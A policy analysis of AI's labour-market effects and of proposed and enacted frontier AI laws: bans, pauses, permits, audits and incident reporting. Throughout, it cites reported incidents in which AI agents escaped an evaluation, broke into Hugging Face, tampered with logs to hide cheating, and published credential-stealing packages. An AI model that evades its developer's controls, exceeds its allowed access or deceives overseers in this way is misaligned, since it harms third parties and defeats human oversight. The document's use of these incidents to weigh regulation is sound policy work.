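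Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end. There would have been about 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, so employment was about 19% lower than it would have been. By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

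Older workers had no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. Over the period, employment rose by about 6% in the full sample and about 4% in the most exposed occupations. The gap among young workers comes mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, as Raymond and Dillon also found at firms that adopted an AI coding assistant. The gap is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper.

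Iscenko and Millet (2026) doubt that AI caused the gap. They found that job vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. When hiring slows for any reason, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds falls first, because so many of them are new hires. A hiring slump that began in early 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI by 2023.

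Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They add that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction. Their reply is good for 2025 and 2026 but weaker for the first year or so.

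They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduate jobs, or that graduate jobs are the ones AI affects. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms, than in national surveys. They present the 19% as a description of what happened, not an estimate of AI's effect.

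### Why other studies find less

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measured how the mix of occupations across the whole workforce changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They compared this with earlier periods, when computers and then the internet spread through workplaces. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, a shrinking share of workers would hold the jobs most at risk. The researchers found a stable labour market, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. A June 2026 update, covered in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, found that the mix had changed slightly faster at first than it did with those technologies but was following a similar path. It found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

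This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. If young people in exposed occupations made up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by about 0.6%, which is easy to miss in a measure of the entire economy. Both studies found no general collapse in jobs.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, a result that is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to compare recent graduates with older graduates, young people without a degree, and recent graduates in earlier summers. The official rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted those who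 said they wanted a job. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

The results may differ partly because the studies compare different people. Averaging all recent graduates together, nurses as well as programmers, can hide a bad year for programmers. The survey also covers far fewer young workers than ADP's records do, so the lack of a significant rise doesn't prove there was none. But Fairlie and Wu also checked whether graduates in exposed occupations did worse in 2026, and they found a clearer pattern for occupations that people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their own gap remains after they allow for remote work, so the two findings conflict.

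Researchers at the regional Federal Reserve banks mostly find that AI has had a limited effect on employment. In January 2026, the Dallas Fed linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers. Fewer people were moving directly into a job from outside the workforce, as someone leaving college might, and layoffs explained little of the decline. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, published by the same bank in September, Smith (2026) concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

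The newest study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), was published by the Cleveland Fed in November. It compares occupations by their exposure to AI and finds that unemployment has risen more in the exposed ones since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations are not losing jobs faster than before, but once unemployed they take longer to find work. This conflicts with the Dallas Fed's January finding that slow job-finding among the unemployed was not the main cause, and with an earlier Yale finding that spells of unemployment had not lengthened for exposed workers. Kaymak had most of another year of data, which may explain some of the conflict.

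The Richmond Fed has tried to estimate how much of the general slowdown AI could explain. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that unemployed people's chance of finding work had fallen most for those in highly exposed occupations and those with steady work histories. In a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall since mid-2023, and they call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor". The other half is roughly an upper limit on AI's share, since job-finding in exposed occupations can fall for other reasons too.

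Evidence from employers is more reassuring. A Federal Reserve survey of executives, described in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply, and that the benefits so far come more from new products and demand than from cutting costs. In a note on the San Francisco Fed's *Board of Governors* page, Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber compared AI adoption with online job advertisements and found no evidence that adoption reduces them. But advertisements may be a poor guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more openings with less intention of filling them.

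### What a legislator could reasonably infer

A legislator could conclude from the July incident that AI agents can now attack another organisation without being told to, and that their developer may find out after the victim does. The main model was an internal one not meant for public use, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered it. Staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 even though they had received an alert, which suggests that a duty to monitor would do little without a rule about who must stop a test and when.

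The same incident is much weaker evidence that AI will soon escape permanently, because people shut these agents down once they knew about them. The claim that people couldn't shut down a far more capable system is a forecast, and a legislator who wants to ban such systems has to defend that forecast as well as cite the incident.

A legislator could fairly say that young people in occupations exposed to AI are finding it harder to get hired and that AI is probably one of the causes, though nobody has shown how large a cause. It would be a mistake to quote 142,393 as the number of jobs AI has destroyed, or to treat low unemployment (4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026)) as proof that AI has harmed nobody. The evidence gives more support to helping people get a first job than to a programme designed for mass unemployment,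 which it does not yet justify.

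## Permits, pauses and bans on the most advanced AI

A permit is a licence to build or release an AI system. A pause forbids everyone to build or release one until a stated event occurs, and a permanent ban has no end date. A later section covers temporary orders against a single model. Permits, pauses and bans act earliest against loss of control, and only they could keep a company from building a system nobody could later shut down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules, and then require that department's approval for new systems.

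### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 3, before they introduced the bill. The bill would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

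The bill they introduced three weeks later appears to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first definition as a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. The second now mentions destroying humanity as well as disempowering it. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds" and does not mention matching people. Both articles paraphrase the bill, and a court would go by the exact words of the statute.

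Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan reports that the sponsors' longer summary treats the last of these as a warning sign to watch for. That is a much milder rule, because officials would only use the sign to decide where to look. A flat ban on systems capable of deception could outlaw most chatbots now in use. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie for a novelist, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with logs to hide their cheating.

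The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the common 10^26 threshold. It would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A similar delay would hold up every new frontier model, and a president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

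Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, much as a bank does from its regulator. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department.

Sanders and Casar also propose in their September summary that the department monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Inspectors could hardly do this without seeing training records and unreleased models, but the sponsors do not explain in the summary what access inspectors would have. Company reports alone would be a poor substitute, since OpenAI took nine days in July to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

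People who broke the law, or tried to get around it, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution. These penalties would frighten executives, but prosecutors might hesitate to use them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a 2002 criminal conviction that the Supreme Court later overturned, and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. Dissolving a company whose software hospitals and banks use every day would harm far more bystanders.

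### Whether existing models already count

Under the wording of September 3, the ban could cover products that people already use. The best models available in December 2026 match or outperform skilled people at much of mathematics, programming and scientific calculation, and they can also draft a contract or translate a novel. That is arguably a broad range of tasks, and a model only has to match people for the ban to apply. OpenAI's president, Brockman, said that the company's Astra model, which was already on sale, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a description nearly the same as the ban's wording.

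The same models are still less dependable than people at some visual tasks and at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. They would be more likely to stay legal if the law applied only to systems that exceed people in most domains. But that also depends on which people the department chose for the comparison. For example, if it tested a model in 20 domains, it might find that the model did at least as well as a typical adult in 16 and better in 14, but at least as well as a leading specialist in only 9 and better in 7.

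| Legal test | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with a leading specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Banned (16 of 20) | Arguable (9 of 20) |
| Exceeds people in most domains | Banned (14 of 20) | Legal (7 of 20) |

Whether a model is compared with a specialist or a typical adult matters at least as much as the change from "match" to "exceed". So does the list of domains, because a department that counted ten kinds of programming separately would get a very different total from one that counted programming once. The phrase about easy modification adds more doubt, because a model might fail the test by itself but pass it after a customer connected it to a search engine and gave it a better memory.

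Nobody can safely test directly whether a system meets the second definition. Officials would have to infer a system's ability to disempower humanity from lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers, copying itself or persuading people to help it. Experts could disagree about whether the same results show that ability. The September summary's reference to "undermining" the government is especially loose, since a system that could run an effective disinformation campaign might qualify.

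Other definitions have different weaknesses. In October 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry were among the signatories of a statement against superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes their target as AI "vastly more capable than humans". That wording clearly excludes current models, but a judge would have no way to tell when a system had become vastly more capable. The vocabulary has since become more confusing, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" as part of "ushering in super intelligence". The scope of a ban would still depend on its own definition, but voters could understandably think that it covered all AI.

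Courts stopped deferring to agencies after the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, but Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to write such definitions. A court would then ask mainly whether the agency had stayed within that authority. The new department could use this power to publish a list of tests and update it each year. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, therefore goes a little too far in arguing that, after *Loper Bright*, legislators can no longer leave the definitions to agencies and must get them right themselves.

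Supporters of the ban think it could work even if its boundary is disputed. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition to Congress, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that laws often regulate categories whose edges require expert interpretation. American drug law, for example, covers chemicals "substantially similar" to listed drugs, and chemists argue in court about what that means. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it substantially similar to a listed drug. An AI law that exposed engineers to 20 years in prison would need a comparable rule, because an engineer may not know whether a half-trained model is covered.

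Yampolskiy's reply addresses uncertainty near the boundary but doesn't settle where the boundary should be. The petition also warns that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. If so, the law has to apply well before that point, to systems that are very capable but not superintelligent, some of which will be useful and harmless. The sponsors could block fewer of these useful systems by banning only the extreme cases and requiring permits for the rest, which is roughly what their bill does if the precursor traits are warning signs.

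### Judging a model before it exists

Officials cannot test a model that a company has not yet trained, so a permit issued before training has to rest on predictions. A useful training plan would state how much computing power the company intended to use, what it would train the model to do, what internet access the model would have, and who could stop the run. Officials could also look at the company's previous model. Developers usually train small versions first and extrapolate from them. This works fairly well for estimating a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for estimating when a particular skill, such as finding security flaws, will appear.

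A regulator could rely less on prediction by granting permission in stages. A company might train up to 10^25 operations, stop for an agreed set of tests, and continue to 10^26 only if the results were acceptable. Drug trials similarly start with a few volunteers before moving to thousands of patients. The Hugging Face incident supports such checks, because the first signs of trouble came during a training run. It also shows that testing can be dangerous, since the agents escaped during an evaluation.

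The regulator would then need a standard for granting permits. In most licensing systems the applicant must show that its product is safe enough, but there is no accepted way to show this for a frontier model. The permit system would work as a ban if the regulator demanded strong proof, and would be close to a formality if it accepted a company's assurance that the tests had found nothing alarming. Much of the law's effect would therefore depend on rules that Congress had not seen when it voted.

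Compute thresholds determine who needs a permit, and they weaken as better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 after three years and fall below the 10^25 limit in the Sanders-Casar bill by the fourth. A company could then build a model as capable as today's frontier models without a permit.

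Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem by bringing more developers over the threshold. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $5.6 million. If the price of computing fell by three-quarters, the run would cost $1.4 million, which many start-ups and universities could afford. A department designed to oversee a few giant companies would then have hundreds of applicants, and lowering the threshold to catch more efficient models would add more.

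Legislators can allow for changes to the threshold, though with some delay. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines the threshold as 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the energy secretary could replace that definition by rule, but only with the approval of Congress.

### Compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the Risk Evaluation Act to find out how dangerous advanced systems are before Congress decides what to forbid. The Energy Department would run a testing programme, and developers would have to comply with it before deploying an advanced system. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a definition of superintelligence that combines long periods of autonomous operation, performance that matches or exceeds people across most domains, and a potential to modify itself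 to escape human control. This definition is stricter than the September 3 wording because ability alone does not meet it. Mistakes in it would also matter less, because the bill uses the term to decide what to study and plan for, and misreading it would not carry a prison sentence.

The testers would look for loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and the risk that an adversary could weaponize a system. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. According to Congress.wiki, the options to consider include "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely to arise. Nationalization would go further in one respect than anything Sanders and Casar propose, because it would put the most powerful AI in government hands.

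A company that deployed a system without complying would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Such a company might prefer paying to delaying a profitable model, unless a court also ordered the model off the market. A small developer could not afford to do the same, so the fine would work better as a share of revenue.

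Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, is another supporter of the idea. Documents from her office describe a programme with the same name, also in the Energy Department, within her much broader bill. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill controls deployment, however, so its tests and fines don't stop a company from training a dangerous model, which can do harm inside the company before it is deployed.

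### A moratorium on data centres

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a blunter approach, halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. According to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it. This would give the industry a strong reason to want a law, because companies could not resume this work without one, whereas at present they can continue if Congress fails to agree.

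The bill is also one of the few proposals that address both loss of control and job displacement. Its findings, listed in *Section by Section* (2026), quote Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and his remark about "summoning the demon", and cite Amodei's forecast about entry-level office work. The law ending the moratorium would have to protect working families as well as guard against catastrophe.

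A moratorium on new data centres would be fairly easy to enforce, because they are very large buildings that need planning permission and a power supply. Officials would not have to define superintelligence or count the computing operations used in training. The moratorium would slow the whole industry, but it would be a poor way to stop any particular system, because existing data centres would keep running and a company could train a dangerous model in them by giving it more of the available chips. Hospitals and small businesses could also face higher prices for ordinary AI services, which run in the same buildings.

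### Voluntary federal review

The Trump administration has relied on agreements with AI companies. An executive order in mid-2026 set up a voluntary federal review of new models before release. In the autumn, the White House reached an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers and created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry it out. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards.

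Voluntary review has advantages. It started without a vote in Congress, and officials can change the tests whenever the technology changes. A company may also be more willing to show a worrying result to a government partner than to an agency that could dissolve it. But a company can decline the review, and a developer in a close race has the most reason to decline when its model is likely to do badly. The next president can also withdraw the order.

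In October the task force started work on a 120-day clock and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine a company that ignores it. An industry body would have the same problem. The organisation that polices American stockbrokers can put a firm out of business by expelling it, but only because federal law requires brokers to belong. Casar says that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

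### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects that the ban would give up medical and economic gains. Sanders and Casar can reply that companies could still use AI that falls outside the ban and the pause, including many specialised models for designing drugs. This answer is reasonable for a short pause but weaker for a permanent ban, because a system that greatly exceeded human scientists might find treatments that they never would. The October 2025 statement is better on this point because it calls for a prohibition only until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely. If Congress adopted that condition, the ban would delay the gains but might not prevent them.

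Some AI company employees support the bill even though they would bear part of the cost. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and considers the gamble a mistake. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Their support is hard to dismiss as marketing, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most AI researchers think.

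Overbreadth is a more serious objection to the bill as the sponsors first described it. A law that might already ban Astra would face immediate court challenges, and companies would reasonably ask why they should obey a pause on future models when their current ones were illegal too. Congress could fix much of this by naming the comparison group, requiring superiority in most domains, and letting a company ask for a ruling before it spends money on training. These changes would also make the ban apply later, so legislators who expect a sudden loss of control have reason to oppose them.

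The proposed department would also hold a great deal of power, since it would decide which companies could build the most valuable technology in the economy. Its secretary would serve at the president's pleasure, so an administration could approve its friends' applications quickly and delay its critics'. Large companies might come to like a regulator that kept new competitors out. The advisory board offers little protection, since it can only advise. Casar argues that the present arrangement is worse. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he called advanced AI "less regulated than the average food truck". He may be right, but Congress could regulate AI without giving one official so much discretion. It could require written reasons for every refusal, set deadlines for decisions and give applicants a quick appeal to a court. It could also separate testing from licensing, so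 that the people who measured a model's abilities did not decide who could sell it.

Opponents also argue that foreign rivals would keep developing advanced AI during an American pause, an objection discussed in the section on international agreements. But the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that British lawmakers have also proposed a ban, and one of them described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

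The Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to take "a more measured approach" to superintelligence, but did not describe one in its statement on the bill. Among the existing proposals, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill fits that description best. It would give the government evidence about dangerous systems within a year or so, and it already has a sponsor from each party. The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. A legislator who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year or two may still prefer the ban, because a testing programme would only just have produced its first recommendations by then. Testing first would be much less risky if superintelligence is a decade away.

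## Safety plans, outside audits and incident reports

The frontier AI laws passed so far are milder than a permit system. Developers can build what they choose if they explain how they manage the risks and report serious failures. California and the EU have such laws in force, and New York's is due to start in January 2027. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add outside checks on the largest companies. These laws are much easier to administer than the permits in the previous section because officials don't have to decide in advance whether a model is safe. But they work only if developers notice their own failures and admit them.

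### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, when it brings in outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must review the plan every year and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days.

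A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public-records law.

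Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill shortly before the first draft of the federal bill appeared in mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois bill, SB 315, with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes.

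### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on companies whose models have "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires companies to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

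A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fills in the details. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety plan, while the public may see only a summary. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

| | California | New York | EU | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
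|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
| Report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Commerce Department |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

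The penalties differ more than the duties do. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue hides one reportable incident for 100 days. California could fine it up to $1 million, about 26 minutes of its revenue. The maximum would be $100 million under the FRONTIER Act and $600 million under the EU's 3% rule, and only the EU's fine is large enough to worry a company of that size.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

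Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill is numbered H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Erin Houchin of Indiana, called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a statement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill, which would also override parts of the state laws.

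The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The three companies below are hypothetical, and each has trained a model above the compute threshold.

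| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a research lab with few customers | $40 million | $12 billion | Frontier developer |
| Birch, a mid-sized chatbot company | $2 billion | $4 billion | Large |
| Cedar, a market leader | $60 billion | $45 billion | Very large |

All three would have to publish a report on each new model when they released it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Birch and Cedar would also have to publish a safety plan, undergo a yearly audit, be listed on a federal register and, normally every three months, submit a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Only Cedar would need continuous assessment by an outside body.

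Alder has spent three times as much as Birch but has the fewest duties, because a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. The sponsors wanted to spare start-ups, but a lab with $12 billion from investors and almost no sales can build a very dangerous model. Congress could fix this by letting spending alone put a company in a higher tier.

The compute threshold has a similar problem. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it but not lower it, even if better training methods made it possible to build dangerous models with less compute. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027. Those changes could widen or narrow the definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

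### Audits and licensed assessors

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside check. Each year, an auditor would assess whether a company followed its own safety plan. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed body, to judge whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough.

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not ask for changes first. The company would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer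 the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours so that the secretary could consider an emergency order. This deadline is separate from the developer's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

The IVO could not order a company to do anything. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to answer its findings, but it lists no penalty for answering that the company will do nothing. The under secretary could write rules requiring some corrections. Without such rules, a company could decline to act on a serious warning unless the danger was grave enough for an emergency order.

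### Whether benefits outweigh risk

IVOs would judge whether a model's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Under the bill, the assessor must consider both the size and the probability of the benefits and harms.

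Suppose Cedar expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes the bill's test. A $200 million safeguard that halved the probability of harm would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, so under Shavell's model of accidents the company should clearly buy it. But the test doesn't require it to, because the model has already passed.

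The test also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful, even when the benefits go to customers and shareholders and the risks fall on strangers. A company with optimistic sales forecasts could therefore justify weaker safeguards. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate p, either. One competent assessor could put it at 0.1% and another at 6%, and the same model would pass easily under the first estimate and fail under the second. A better rule would require every precaution whose cost is small compared with the harm it prevents, and would also require the model's overall benefits to outweigh its risks.

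### Legal definitions of loss of control

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines loss of control, although both use the phrase in their lists of reportable incidents.

| Source | What it covers | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reports | "Loss of control of a frontier model", undefined | Death or bodily injury |
| FRONTIER Act, incident reports | "Loss of control of such model", undefined | None |
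| Both, definition of catastrophic risk | A model evading the control of its developer or user | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | No mention of loss of control | Death, or serious harm of a listed kind |
| EU Code of Practice, risks to assess | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | None |

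The missing definition of "loss of control" matters most in the FRONTIER Act, because the Act has no injury requirement to narrow the phrase. If an agent deleted a test database against instructions and an engineer stopped it a minute later, that would be a loss of control on a loose reading, and developers might have to send the government thousands of such reports a year. On the strict reading in the *International AI Safety Report*, even the Hugging Face break-in would not count. Each company would choose its own reading until a court or regulator corrected it, and the strict one would mean less paperwork and embarrassment.

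The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, has proposed changes to SB 53 that would have developers report specific events and that avoid the phrase "loss of control". Developers would report, for example, a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone was hurt. An engineer can tell much more easily whether a model left its sandbox than whether the company had lost control of it.

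### The Hugging Face incident under each law

SB 53 was in force in July 2026, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the damage is far greater than what the agents caused.

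The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Some agents did tamper with logs. SB 53 exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but the tests were designed to measure hacking, so the exemption may not apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide that the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI thinks no developer can make that judgment with confidence. The incident also had to involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it is not clear from public information whether the main model was. A company reluctant to report would therefore have had several arguments for not doing so, though a careful one might have reported anyway.

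New York's law was not yet in force. If the FRONTIER Act had been law, it would have covered the incident much more clearly, since it requires no injury and its exemption for evaluations applies only to deception. The 72-hour reporting period would have begun when OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20, so the report would have been due on July 23. A regulator could argue that the period began with the June 27 alert, which staff had traced to agents. A report by June 30 would have reached the government ten days before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials, but it could have helped only if someone in the Commerce Department had read it and called OpenAI.

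OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, although it was unclear whether it had to. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. According to LawAI, only harm to property plausibly fits, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on July 9, was also involved, and this gave the AI Office a stronger claim to a report on the whole incident.

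In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report this incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Either the law left real doubt about which incidents count, or OpenAI reported the other incident because it was already public. Both are problems for a system that relies on companies to report their own incidents.

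American officials mostly used powers unrelated to AI, such as the subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, concluded that the law needed to change. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on September 18, told officials to recommend a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover recently reported losses of control.

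### Plans that developers write for themselves

Letting companies write their own safety plans has an advantage. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on an early draft of the federal bill, compares this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which managers design their company's financial controls and auditors test them.

Congress therefore doesn't have to write the safety methods of 2026 into a statute that may last for decades. But financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards, and AI safety has no comparable standards yet.

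A company that can be fined for breaking its own safety plan has a reason to promise very little in it. If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts were in its published plan, a regulator could check the times and fine the company for breaking the rule, whereas a promise to "respond appropriately to alerts" would be almost impossible to break.

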